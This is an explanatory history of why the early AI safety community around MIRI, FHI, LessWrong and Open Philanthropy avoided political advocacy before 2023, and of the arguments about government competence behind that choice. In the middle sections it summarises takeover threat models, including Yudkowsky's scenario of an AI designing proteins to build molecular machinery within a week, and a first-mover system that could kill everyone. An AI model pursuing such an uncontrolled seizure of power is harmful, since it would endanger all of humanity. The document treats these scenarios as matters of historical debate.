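# Why the early AI safety community avoided politics and policy advocacy

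## Who the early AI safety community was and what it believed about politics

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including causing human extinction. From about 2000 until the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, most of the people who worried about the most extreme harms belonged to a small network of researchers, bloggers and donors centred in the San Francisco Bay Area and Oxford. They thought that AI might become the most consequential technology in history and that nobody knew how to control it. Yet few of them asked any government to act. They worked on mathematics and philosophy, recruited computer scientists and funded research. Several of the network's organisations began to press openly for laws and treaties only in 2023.

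Most people in the early AI safety community came from two overlapping movements. The rationalist community was made up of writers and readers of the blogs Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and Slate Star Codex (later Astral Codex Ten), who shared an interest in how to reason well. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement to find and fund the ways of doing the most good per dollar or hour. Many effective altruists came to accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and this led naturally to worrying about AI.

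### The organisations

The oldest of them is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), the founders wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem of making such a system safe. It spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities of people who might help. From 2013, under its present name, it concentrated on mathematical research.

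MIRI was never large. When Open Philanthropy explained its $500,000 grant to the institute in 2016, it put MIRI's budget at about $2 million a year. Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, said that with $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves he would stop spending extra time on fundraising. A budget of that size would pay for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones. By July 2022 MIRI had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI turned to politics late, and its *April 2024 Newsletter* named public communication and policy change as its new top priority.

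In 2009 Yudkowsky started the forum LessWrong with his posts from Overcoming Bias, where he and the economist Robin Hanson had been the main writers since November 2006. (LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* dates the start to February, the EA Forum to early March.) According to the LessWrong history, he had made less progress on AI safety than he wanted, so he began teaching the reasoning skills he thought the work required, in order to find and train other researchers. This bears on the forum's attitude to politics, because if political argument ruins people's reasoning, then for Yudkowsky it also leaves fewer people who might solve the problem. Scott Alexander joined LessWrong soon after it opened and started his own blog around 2013. Activity on the forum then fell steadily through 2015 and 2016, as *A Brief History of LessWrong* records, until a team led by Oliver Habryka took it over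 in 2017.

The community's academic wing was at Oxford, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 with three years of funding. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, remembers three salaried researchers besides the director in the early period and about 40 staff at the peak, just before the pandemic. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which began as a chapter of a book on existential risk and outgrew it, brought the argument about AI to general readers. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined FHI to establish a Governance of AI Program, which became its largest team and left the university in 2021 as the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). FHI closed on 16 April 2024, after a long quarrel with the Faculty of Philosophy over hiring and fundraising.

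Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which was the largest EA-aligned funder of AI safety work in this period. Its 2018 grant of £13.3 million to FHI was based on what was then the largest donation Oxford's philosophy faculty had ever received. It also funded 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded in Oxford in 2011. 80,000 Hours advised ambitious graduates on which jobs would do the most good, and a fair number took its advice. A few people at these two organisations therefore had considerable influence over whether young people worried about AI became mathematicians, civil servants or campaigners.

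### Research, advice, lobbying and campaigning

The early community put most of its effort into technical alignment, the attempt to make an AI system reliably pursue what people want from it. FHI's researchers, for instance, studied how to isolate a powerful system, how to make it accept correction and interruption, and how it might learn human values by observing human behaviour, none of which requires legislation.

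AI governance covers the norms, laws, policies and institutions, public and private, that shape how AI is built and used. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) described the subject as how humanity can best navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI, and still called the field new and relatively neglected. The case for it at FHI was that even if somebody solved alignment, companies and governments would still have to adopt the solution, including those in a hurry. Sandberg attributes the 2017 programme to the growing realisation that a technical answer alone might not be enough.

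The aversion to politics applied more strongly to some kinds of governance work than to others. If someone proposes licensing large AI systems, a policy researcher studies whether licensing would work, and an adviser explains the options to officials who have asked for help. A lobbyist tries to get particular legislators to vote for the licensing bill, and a public campaigner tries to get voters to demand it. The last two are advocacy, which means pressing officials or the public to adopt a stated policy. American law makes a similar distinction. A charity with 501(c)(3) status may do unlimited research but only a limited amount of lobbying, and Bourgon mentions that this status still somewhat restricts MIRI's policy programmes.

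Open Philanthropy's grants give a rough picture of where the community stood. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which it published in late 2020, lists 37 grants since 2015 that were at least partly for AI governance. Seventeen were made in 2020, so this spending was still new. Most of the recipients were universities and think tanks. The closest to campaigning groups were the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, and the Future of Life Institute, discussed below. The funder clearly accepted research and expert advice. It also accepted advocacy in principle, and said it would back "research and advocacy" for aims it had become convinced of, but it had become convinced of only a few, such as better methods for gaining high assurance in advanced AI systems.

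MIRI had less to do with government. Bourgon writes that before 2023 it mostly did alignment research and outreach to technical people who might do the research themselves.

### Four claims against advocacy

People who argued against political work usually had one or more of four claims in mind, and often ran them together.

The incompetence claim is that governments are slow, badly informed and prone to reward the appearance of action, so a law about AI would probably miss the danger or make it worse. On this view, the quality of a researcher's original proposal hardly matters.

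The race claim is that officials who came to believe AI could be overwhelmingly powerful might want to have it before anyone else did, which would start a race between governments to build advanced AI first. A warning about AI would then be an attention hazard, meaning that it would lead someone to pursue a dangerous possibility by drawing attention to it.

The prematurity claim was that nobody yet knew what to ask for. Open Philanthropy made the most careful version of this claim, which concerned intermediate goals. These are nearer aims that people pursue because they should improve the eventual outcome of transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did). For many of these goals, including tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, Open Philanthropy's staff could not tell whether success would do good or harm. They called this sign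 uncertainty.

The last claim is that political fighting could damage the community's norms and alliances. It rewards loyalty over accuracy, so a group that took it up might lose the habits of thought that made it useful. The group might also lose the goodwill of AI developers, whose cooperation any safety technique would eventually need.

The safety community had some reason to worry about losing that goodwill. It had close ties to AI developers. Demis Hassabis spoke at FHI's first AI conference in January 2011, when his company DeepMind was new, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was one of four technical advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy in 2016. Those ties could weaken even without a political dispute. In its 2016 grant explanation, Open Philanthropy complained that MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways", and that this had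 made mainstream AI researchers dismissive of the alignment problem or afraid of association with it. A campaign to restrict the researchers' work seemed likely to do more damage, but this is an inference, because Open Philanthropy was describing conduct in a technical debate and had no failed lobbying campaign to cite.

Another reason for staying out of politics does not depend on any of the four claims. A person can think government action is possible and still expect more from mathematics. Bourgon says that until recently MIRI had much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement, because the obstacles to an agreement were so obvious. An institute with $2 million a year could have stayed out of politics for that reason alone.

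### How the claims come apart

Each of the four claims could be true while the other three were false. Open Philanthropy, for example, combined the prematurity claim with considerable respect for what governments can do. Its 2020 post opens with the Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons. Two foundations funded a task force, one of its authors briefed two senators, and the senators built a consensus in the Senate within about a month. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. The post tells this story with admiration, which shows that Open Philanthropy did not think legislators were hopeless, but in 2020 nobody had an equivalent bill to give them.

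The claims can also contradict each other. A government too inept to regulate AI may well be too inept to race to build it, because the same procurement rules, shortage of technical staff and short attention span would hamper a crash programme. Both claims could still be true if racing takes less skill than regulating. A licensing authority has to tell dangerous systems from harmless ones, while a government in a hurry can give companies money and remove obstacles. Both could also be true if the inept regulator is at home and the capable racer is abroad. Someone who makes both claims needs to support one of these explanations with evidence.

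The race claim is also hard to reconcile with the prematurity claim. Anyone certain that warning governments would start a race is certain that at least one political act would do harm. If it is as hard to tell whether political acts would help or harm as Open Philanthropy thought, then the harm from a warning is also a guess. And if the incompetence claim were true in its strongest form, years of research to find the right request would have had little point, since no government could have carried it out.

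The claims led to different rules of conduct. Someone whose only objection was that it was too early could brief officials freely, as long as they didn't propose legislation. Someone who feared a race had reason to avoid even briefings, and perhaps to keep some research unpublished. Concern for norms and alliances ruled out a loud public campaign but not private conversations with civil servants.

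FHI's theorists added a reason for individuals to defer to the group. Sandberg describes the unilateralist's curse, which he, Bostrom and Thomas Douglas set out in a 2016 paper. It arises when any one member of a group can take an action that affects everybody, and each has to guess whether the action is good. The more members there are, the more likely it is that someone will overestimate its value and act. A warning to a head of state fits the pattern, because nobody can take it back. The three proposed a principle of conformity or, better, an institution to coordinate the decision. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but a group that follows it will also hold back when the lone optimist is right.

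### Early exceptions

The community was generally averse to lobbying for AI laws, but some of its members did engage in politics before 2023.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity founded in 2014 by the physicist Max Tegmark and others, used open letters from the start. In January 2015 it called for research on making AI robust and beneficial, but made no demands of governments. In July 2015 it called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. This was clearly advocacy, although it concerned armies using AI on purpose rather than AI that nobody could control. The letters did not isolate FLI from the rest of the AI safety community. FHI staff took part in its conferences in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar in 2017, and Open Philanthropy funded it every year from 2015 to 2018.

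Jason Matheny, an FHI alumnus, went into government instead. He ran IARPA, the research-funding agency of the US intelligence services, and in 2016 co-chaired the group that wrote the federal government's strategic plan for AI research. He later founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy funded in 2019. Working as a civil servant is not lobbying, so his career is consistent with the claim that policy advocacy was premature. It is harder to reconcile with the belief that officials are beyond help or should not hear about AI at all.

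The public also began hearing about AI risk in 2018, when Kelsey Piper, an effective altruist, started covering it for Vox, a general news site. She wrote as a journalist and did not call for any particular law, but anyone who took the attention hazard seriously should still have been uneasy about her coverage.

FHI had the earliest contacts with officials. Sandberg says that the institute's ethos favoured reaching out to policymakers, and that its first backer, the Oxford Martin School, expected researchers to be able to answer "so what?". Toby Ord and Nick Beckstead, who was later the lead investigator for Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI, wrote a chapter on existential risk for the 2014 annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser. In October 2015, Bostrom spoke at the United Nations about AI and international security. Eight people from FHI gave presentations to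 the UK parliament, Dafoe addressed a European Parliament subcommittee on security and defence, and several junior researchers went on secondment to government departments.

Sandberg worked at FHI and warns that his history is not unbiased, so his remarks on the institute's influence deserve some caution. Much of this activity also had little to do with AI. Two of the eight who went to parliament, Gregory Lewis and Cassidy Nelson, were specialists in biological risk, and the pandemic did much to help FHI gain access to policymakers. Nearly all of the activity was advice of the kind an Oxford academic might give on any subject. Some people at FHI wanted to go slowly on AI in particular. Carrick Flynn, who was with the governance programme at its launch in 2017, published advice that year to hold back policy proposals.

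## Early rationalist writing on politics and officials, 2007 to 2017

By the time Flynn gave that advice, LessWrong readers had been hearing reasons to avoid politics for ten years. Most came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in separate pieces about how people argue, how many people a plan needs, and whether the public would ever become alarmed. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI in the early 2010s, tried to learn from history how well officials cope with new dangers.

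### "Politics is the Mind-Killer"

In *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, a short post published on 18 February 2007, Yudkowsky gave an evolutionary explanation for why people argue about the minimum wage as if their lives depended on it. Among our ancestors, he argued, being on the wrong side of an argument could get a person killed. He wrote that people treat political arguments as soldiers. Once they have picked a side, they back every argument for it and attack every argument against it, because conceding a point feels like treason. He thought this happened even to scientists who weigh evidence fairly at work.

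Yudkowsky's advice was much narrower than his title. He advised writers to avoid examples from current politics when making a point about science or rationality, and to use something like the French Revolution when the point itself was political. His main example was a stock problem from AI research: if all Quakers are pacifists, no Republicans are pacifists, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, is Nixon a pacifist? He suspected that whoever invented it wanted to mock Republicans, who might then feel unwelcome in the field. He said outright that he was not telling people to be apolitical, and he called politics "an important domain to which we should individually apply our rationality".

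The post's wording partly explains why avoiding politics became a norm. Yudkowsky wrote that politics is a terrible domain for learning or discussing rationality "unless all the discussants are already rational". LessWrong existed to teach rationality and new people kept joining, so this exception could never apply there. He also wrote that people should apply their rationality to politics "individually", which left readers free to vote or study a bill at home but did not cover campaigning for a law, which people do together.

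The advice also became stricter as people repeated it. When LessWrong reran the post in April 2011, *[SEQ RERUN] Politics is the Mind-Killer* included a summary from the community's wiki whose advice began "If you must talk about politics". The forum's 2017 guidelines for front-page posts linked to the essay, as did a moderators' notice about election discussion in January 2020. One member titled a comment *It was actually Lesswrong which made me realize politics is mostly bunk*. A LessWrong post, *EY “Politics is the Mind Killer” sighting at Washington Examiner and Reason.com*, reported that the columnist Gene Healy had quoted the phrase to argue that politics makes us worse.

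Yudkowsky's opinion of elections may have encouraged the broad reading. In his *Long-dreaded politics post*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that Yudkowsky saw the American general election as a meaningless popularity contest between two cartoon aliens. Aaronson disagreed completely and said the choice between the parties was easy.

Many people on LessWrong objected to the norm against discussing politics. By January 2012, one had written a post called *"Politics is the mind-killer" is the mind-killer*. One commenter found it weird that a forum could discuss ethics and how a superintelligent machine might remake the world, yet expect never to reach a political controversy. The commenter argued that such a machine would probably cut every politician's income and status, and that any method of combining humanity's values would need something like a vote. Another critic pointed out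 that courts seek the truth by pitting two sides against each other, so a consistent forum would also have to ban discussion of trials. Others thought the slogan had only ever been about party loyalty, and that members discussed political principles all the time, usually politely.

If they were right, the norm was no obstacle to discussing AI licensing, which no party had taken up. The post supports the claim that politics damages a community's habits of thought, but it gives no reason to think a law on AI would fail.

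### How many people a plan needs

Yudkowsky had already argued more directly against relying on politics. In August 2006 he finished a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for a 2008 book edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky (2006) sorted plans for reducing a risk by how much cooperation they require. A unanimous strategy fails if a single person or small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most but not all of a large group, such as a country's voters or legislators, to act in a certain way. A local strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place to finish a particular task.

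He thought unanimous strategies were impossible. Majoritarian ones sometimes worked, but they took decades and considerable luck, and he warned that history books cover the few movements that had an impact and omit the many that came to nothing. He wrote that people unwilling to devote their whole lives to such a movement should not bother, and that one life would not be enough anyway. He thought local strategies were easier, since raising a hundred million dollars, though hard, seemed to him vastly easier than changing world politics.

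Yudkowsky thought that which strategy could work for AI depended on what AI turned out to be like. Legislation could help if the first advanced system could not cause a catastrophe by itself and many well-behaved systems could protect people from a few bad ones. It would then be enough for most developers to be careful, because civilisation would survive the mistakes that others made. Lawmakers could require researchers to publish their plans for keeping AI "Friendly", his word for AI that reliably does good, or penalise researchers whose systems caused damage.

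Yudkowsky planned mainly for what he called a first-mover effect, in which the first system to pass some threshold of intelligence could kill everyone or, if properly built, prevent anyone from making a hostile one. A law that most developers obeyed would then give no protection, because a single developer who broke it could build the system that killed everyone. But a single careful team could solve the problem for everybody if it got there first and made no mistake.

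The same scheme discouraged attempts to slow AI down. A local effort can speed up a desirable technology, but slowing a dangerous one takes a majority, and stopping it altogether tends to take everyone. This gave an institute as small as MIRI a reason to work on safe AI design rather than ask other people to stop.

Yudkowsky admitted that he could not calculate the odds of a sudden jump in intelligence, but he argued that it was still safer to prepare for one. If the jump never came, people could switch to a plan for making most AIs Friendly, and the technical work would still be useful. This argument is reasonable for the technical work but much less convincing for politics, since by his own account a movement takes decades to build. If people discovered late that AI was improving gradually, and that legislation would therefore help, they would have no movement in place to push for it.

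### Why a sudden jump made legislation look irrelevant

The belief in a sudden jump was older than the rationalist community. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace it to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. The improved machines would find further improvements and soon far surpass human intelligence, a process Good called an "intelligence explosion".

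Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter gives an example in which an AI works out how to design proteins, has them made, and uses them to build molecular machinery that can rearrange matter on a large scale. He guessed that this might take about a week from the moment the AI could solve the protein problem. To a mind running a million times faster than ours, a week would be some 19,500 years. He stressed that this was only a scenario he had thought of, but a week would be too short for any parliament to pass a bill in response.

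A rapid advance in AI would also leave no time for law to improve in the usual way. Governments mostly regulate after people get hurt and somebody finds out why, and regulators then learn from the next few accidents. If AI went from harmless to unstoppable in a week, there might be no smaller accidents to learn from. Officials would have to act on theory alone, before anything bad had happened, and their rules would have to bind every laboratory on earth. This argument doesn't depend on officials being stupid, since even an excellent regulator would fail if it missed a single team.

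Still, the argument has gaps. A fast jump shortens the time after the threshold, but a government could still use the years before it to control who was allowed to approach it. The need for near-unanimity is also much less of an obstacle if only a handful of projects have the means to build such a system. Passing a law that covers five companies is hard, but it isn't impossible like passing one that covers every clever programmer.

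In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length on Overcoming Bias about whether such a jump would happen, and MIRI published their exchange as a book in 2013. Hanson expected many firms to improve AI bit by bit and to trade what they learned, so that no single project would get far ahead of the rest of the world. If AI develops that way, laws and markets matter about as much as they do for any other powerful industry.

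### Muehlhauser's question about elites

In 2013 Muehlhauser asked on LessWrong, in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, whether the people who run governments and companies would cope with human-level AI without the special efforts that Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought necessary. He listed several reasons to worry. Smart people said unreasonable things about AI safety, and many who had expected AI soon had not taken safety seriously. Elites had handled the financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War badly. AI might also arrive suddenly.

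He then made an argument for hope and credited its structure to Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher. Visible signals will probably appear before AI becomes dangerous, because performance in fields such as vision, speech and games mostly improves smoothly. When elites see danger coming, they tend to take precautions, as they did against asteroids, and AI threatens them personally in a way that climate change may not. They can also find good advice with crude rules, such as asking Nobel laureates. Early AI systems could then help make later ones safe.

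Muehlhauser was "not very comforted". He put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signals above 10 per cent, thought that elites often fail to act even with plenty of warning, and expected their precautions to be insufficient. But his estimate still left up to a 90 per cent chance of visible signals, in which case it might have been useful to prepare officials to interpret them.

Two weeks or so later he collected other people's opinions in *Elites and AI*, with his own answer now at "probably not". Wei Dai, a cryptographer, expected elites to scramble to slow AI at the last minute, probably too late. The economist James Miller worried about investors. If an AI project will either make a fortune or end the world, a selfish investor can ignore the second outcome, since money will be worthless then anyway. (Miller counted this as a reason for pessimism, though it is also a textbook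 case for regulation.)

The optimists were just as close to MIRI. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expected governments to grow concerned as human-level AI approached, and each control problem to be only slightly harder than ones people had already faced. Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI, noted that nobody profits if AI kills everyone, so people have a strong incentive to solve the problem together. Jonah Sinick, formerly of the charity evaluator GiveWell, pointed out that governments had built more than 10,000 nuclear weapons but had used only two in war.

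Muehlhauser warned that his sample represented no particular group, and a commenter called it "very locally biased". Muehlhauser's evidence for Yudkowsky's pessimism was a remark about whether several competing AIs would be safer than one, and one reader pointed out that this remark wasn't about politicians. Another asked why everyone assumed that superhuman AI would be "some sort of sudden absolute thing". He thought aeroplanes were a better comparison than the atomic bomb, because they were slow and unreliable for years before they became decisive in war. A third suggested giving AI to a boring government department full of people with doctorates, and wondered how hard it would be for a few LessWrong users to get jobs in one.

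### Seven cases from history

MIRI then asked Sinick to study how policymakers had handled earlier problems that resembled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It promised in advance to publish the whole email exchange. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) summarised what he had found by September.

Sinick and Muehlhauser judged each case by six features they expected of AGI. The threat would come at an unpredictable time, and the world would have little experience of it. Success might require global coordination and a lot of careful preparation. Policymakers would have strong personal reasons to solve the problem, and failure would be a disaster for the whole world.

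The 2008 financial crisis was the closest parallel to AI, although Sinick's account relied on a single book by Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. Recessions hurt most businesses and many powerful people, yet they failed to foresee and prevent this one. Senior officials had ignored Brooksley Born's warnings about excessive borrowing, and no agency was responsible for some of the risks. Sinick called the episode "a small but significant challenge" to the view that policymakers would deal successfully with AI.

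He set climate change aside because its worst effects would fall on poor people in poor countries, not on the officials who had to act. Geomagnetic storms were too small a threat, since even at the top estimate of $30 billion a year they would cost $1.5 trillion over fifty years, while the financial crisis cost Americans alone about $13 trillion. Global coordination succeeded in eradicating smallpox, but the disease was thousands of years old and many countries had already eliminated it at home.

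Sinick had only glanced at the other three cases. Experts disagreed too much about cyberwarfare for him to reach a quick verdict. He thought governments might have acted surprisingly quickly against ozone-damaging chemicals, but he had read only the first hundred pages of a book about it. He guessed that leaders had made many poor decisions in the Cuban missile crisis, and that even a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war would count against them.

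MIRI said it could draw no confident conclusions, and it was right, because one failure studied through one book, with the ozone case unfinished, cannot show how competent governments are. But the cases don't look chosen to support one side. The criteria excluded smallpox, which counts in governments' favour, and also climate change, which Muehlhauser had cited against them months before. Sinick was one of the optimists, so he was reporting evidence against his own leaning.

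Muehlhauser kept gathering material by listening to audiobooks at double speed and posting passages on LessWrong. He called this the "collection" stage of the project without the "analysis". At first he chose from the 2,000 bestselling non-fiction titles on Audible, and many of his choices were about nuclear weapons, spies and Wall Street. Bestsellers on those subjects are unlikely to include much about officials doing their jobs properly.

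Using any of this as a case against advocacy has a deeper problem. MIRI wanted to know whether officials would manage without extra help, in order to decide how much effort AI risk deserved. If they probably would not, that is a reason to do something, which could as easily be briefing officials as proving theorems. It is a reason to leave officials alone only if outsiders could not help them do better, and the 2013 posts hardly examined whether they could.

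### The missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* appeared on MIRI's website in October 2017, shortly before *Inadequate Equilibria*, his book on why institutions fail. It starts with an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who sat alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, but only 10 per cent did when two actors in the room ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm, besides telling people about a fire, lets everyone know that everyone else knows, so nobody feels silly for leaving.

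Yudkowsky predicted that AGI would have no fire alarm, meaning no moment when worry became acceptable to everyone at once. There would be warning signs, but people could always dispute what they meant, and respectable people would go on saying that AGI was decades away until it was very close. He meant this as a reason to start work immediately. But it was discouraging for anyone thinking about policy, because if he was right, a politician who waited for public concern before acting would wait until it was too late.

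In a 2023 LessWrong discussion, a commenter who had been pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021 partly retracted that view. The commenter wrote that "the basic idea of this post was false", since some developments had alarmed a good number of people and "really changed the landscape". The comment does not name the post, but the description fits the fire alarm essay. The commenter also resolved to trust Yudkowsky's rhetoric less where he had no clear model behind it, but still thought it pretty likely that governments would do something catastrophically counterproductive within a few years.

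How badly Yudkowsky's prediction failed depends on what he meant. If he meant that nothing would alarm large numbers of people while there was still time to act, the reaction to ChatGPT counts heavily against him. If he meant only that experts would never all agree that the moment had come, he may still be right. Someone deciding in 2018 whether to prepare a bill would have cared mainly about the first claim, since legislators can act without agreement among all experts.

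The pessimism also affected how LessWrong users regarded people who talked to officials. One researcher later guessed that the prevailing opinion on the forum in 2019 would have been that Toby Ord's engagement with the United Nations was probably a waste of time. The researcher, then a junior member of FHI and an organiser of the Human-aligned AI Summer School, thought that Ord's book *The Precipice* had since given some people at the UN a fairly sane picture of the risk. This is one insider's guess, and the insider was sympathetic to Ord's approach.

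The same researcher also attributed much of what FHI left undone to a shortage of people. Around 2019 the researcher proposed healing the growing split between people working on AI ethics and those working on AI safety, for example by paying for each group to attend the other's conferences, but nobody at FHI had the time. A plan to test ways of talking to the public about extreme risks made no progress for the same reason. By this account, FHI had dozens of topics that each needed their own organisation but got about a fifth of one junior person's working week.

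## The FDA and Covid-19 as evidence about government competence

MIRI's historical cases were largely inconclusive in 2013, but rationalists later found a more vivid example of institutional failure in American medicine, especially in the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which drugs companies may sell in the United States. Yudkowsky made a delayed treatment for infants the central case of *Inadequate Equilibria*. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, dealt with the agency's rules at work. When Covid-19 arrived, many of their readers already believed that the FDA caused deaths, and some later predicted that governments would handle AI no better.

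### Fish oil for infants

Some newborns cannot digest food, so doctors feed them through a vein. The standard American fluid took its fat from soybean oil, and many babies on it developed liver disease. A European fluid called Omegaven used fish oil. Yudkowsky quoted figures from a 2012 diet book in which 12 of 49 infants on soybean oil died and six needed a liver transplant, a combined rate of 37 per cent, compared with 9 per cent on fish oil. Only one American hospital, Boston Children's, could then provide a better formula, and selling it across state lines was illegal. By 2016 a doctor elsewhere could apply for a special permit, but only once the baby's liver was damaged.

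Yudkowsky wrote his explanation as a conversation in which a visitor from a better-run planet asks why nobody riots. Simplicio answers that people are cowards and sheep, while Cecie blames incentives. She says scientists get little credit for the large trial that would settle the matter, because journals reward discoveries and universities hire people who publish in those journals. The public hears so many appeals for outrage that it cannot tell which are justified. Nobody can fix this alone, though everyone might be better off if they all changed at once. In his *Book Review* (2017), Alexander called the book a theodicy, an attempt to explain how a world run by the market's invisible hand came to contain so much evil.

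Cecie's theory is about institutions in general, and most of the people in it are scientists, editors and voters. It would apply just as well to AI companies, whose staff might all prefer to go slower while each company fears falling behind, so it is a poor reason to trust private laboratories over regulators. Some LessWrong readers argued that regulation is how societies escape such traps. One of them responded to the claim that no hospital publishes its results because none would gain by going first, pointing out that American hospital statistics had been public for years, largely because of the Obama administration.

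A collection of current scandals also cannot show how often institutions fail, because it leaves out the ones that somebody has fixed. Yudkowsky used to cite infections from tubes in patients' veins, which killed 60,000 Americans a year even though a five-item checklist could cut them by half. When he looked again in 2015, hospitals had started taking such precautions and infections had fallen by 43 per cent, so he switched to the example of the infants. The FDA then approved Omegaven in July 2018, within a year of the book's publication.

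### What the FDA actually did

Alexander retold the Omegaven story in a 2021 attack on the FDA. He claimed that the agency did things this stupid and destructive "every single hour of every single day". The economist Alex Tabarrok reprinted the passage in *The FDA Is Still Much Too Strict* (2021). After a reader sent him a review that found little formal evidence for Omegaven, Alexander went back to a long speech by Kathleen Gura, the Boston pharmacist who did the most to get it approved.

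The history he then gave in *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story* is much more favorable to the agency. In 2002 Gura needed a soy-free fluid for a child with an allergy, and the FDA let her import Omegaven within 48 hours. A colleague tested the leftover Omegaven on mice and found that it prevented liver disease. The team wrote almost 20 grant proposals, and the funders all replied that everyone knew the fats were not to blame. In 2004 the hospital gave Omegaven to a baby who was likely to die without it, and he recovered. The FDA kept approving it patient by patient, and in 2006 it paid for a small randomised trial in which mortality fell to a quarter.

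That result made a larger trial almost impossible, because the hospital refused to put babies in a control group. Fresenius, which made Omegaven, saw no profit in an expensive application for a cheap treatment of a rare disease. It did not apply until 2012, after Gura's team had started what she called a "media war", and approval took another six years.

Alexander admitted several mistakes. He had said doctors added fish oil to the old fluid, when they had switched to a different one, and he had left out how thin the evidence was. In *Contra Drum On The Fish Oil Story* he also cut his estimate of the avoidable delay from twenty years to between five and ten. The blogger Kevin Drum thought nothing remained of the case against the FDA, since Gura criticised almost everybody else. Alexander answered by imagining a censorship board that takes ten years and $100 million to approve any news story.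 A reporter who found lead in a city's water might be grateful to the board's helpful staff, but children would still drink the water for ten years. Alexander objected to the decision to make every treatment illegal until somebody pays for approval.

Drum was right that the episode does not show that officials were stupid. Alexander's revised argument still holds after this correction, but it has a different lesson for AI. If good staff can do harm by administering a badly designed law, then it matters a great deal who designs the law, and people who understood AI had some reason to help design laws about it.

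### Who gets the blame

The usual explanation for such a high hurdle is that regulators get more blame for deaths caused by drugs they approve than for deaths caused by their delays. If the FDA approves a drug that kills a hundred people, their families find out, and journalists and legislators can blame the officials who approved it. But if a delayed drug would have saved a thousand people, most of their families never learn that it existed. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore demand more evidence than one who counts both kinds of death equally.

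Roots of Progress' *Who regulates the regulators?* extends this account to the ethics boards that review medical research. Doctors could choose whether to give a heart-attack patient aspirin, but if they systematically recorded what happened, a board could step in. Alexander estimated that each year the boards save a handful of lives and cause between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths. The tenfold range suggests that the estimate is rough, but even at the lower end, the boards would cause far more deaths than they prevent.

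But the FDA is also sometimes too lax. In 2021 it approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease, against the view of its own advisory committee. One reader in *Highlights From The Comments On Aducanumab* agreed with Alexander that the agency was not too lax on average, but said nobody in the field thought there was a serious chance that this drug worked. Open to Debate (2023) introduced a discussion of the agency with two headlines, one about deaths from slow vaccine approval and the other about safety problems in a third of new drugs after approval.

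Applied to AI, the argument about blame predicts that regulators would be too strict. That would alarm people who wanted the benefits of AI quickly, but the safety community mostly feared that developers would not be careful enough. The same incentives would lead to weak regulation only if voters blamed officials more for lost products and lost ground to rivals than for a danger that is still theoretical. This is plausible, but the FDA's record is not evidence for it. Fear of blame would also do little to motivate officials to prevent human extinction, since nobody would be left to blame them.

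### Covid-19 and slow takeoff

The pandemic seemed to confirm these complaints. Early in 2020 the American government distributed faulty test kits while FDA rules held up laboratories that had developed their own. Health officials told healthy people they did not need masks, then reversed the advice in April. Alexander criticised these decisions, as did Zvi Mowshowitz, whose long weekly posts on the pandemic had many rationalist readers. Both also thought vaccines came too slowly. Pfizer sent the FDA its final trial data on 20 November 2020, and the agency authorised the vaccine on 11 December. Critics estimated that each week of delay led to at least 4,000 deaths.

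Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, drew lessons for AI from the pandemic in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, which she published by June 2020. "Takeoff" means the transition to very powerful AI. She used Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in a single year. Many people found the prospect of a slow takeoff reassuring, because governments could learn from early problems, act on warning signs and agree in time that the danger was serious.

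Krakovna argued that Covid had offered all these advantages and that most institutions had wasted them. They had dealt with SARS but did not adapt its lessons to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Western governments had at least a month's warning from China, but most failed to stock up on protective equipment. In March, people were still calling the disease "just like the flu". She concluded that unless institutions improved, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one. She also said the pandemic had changed her assessment of AI risk only a little.

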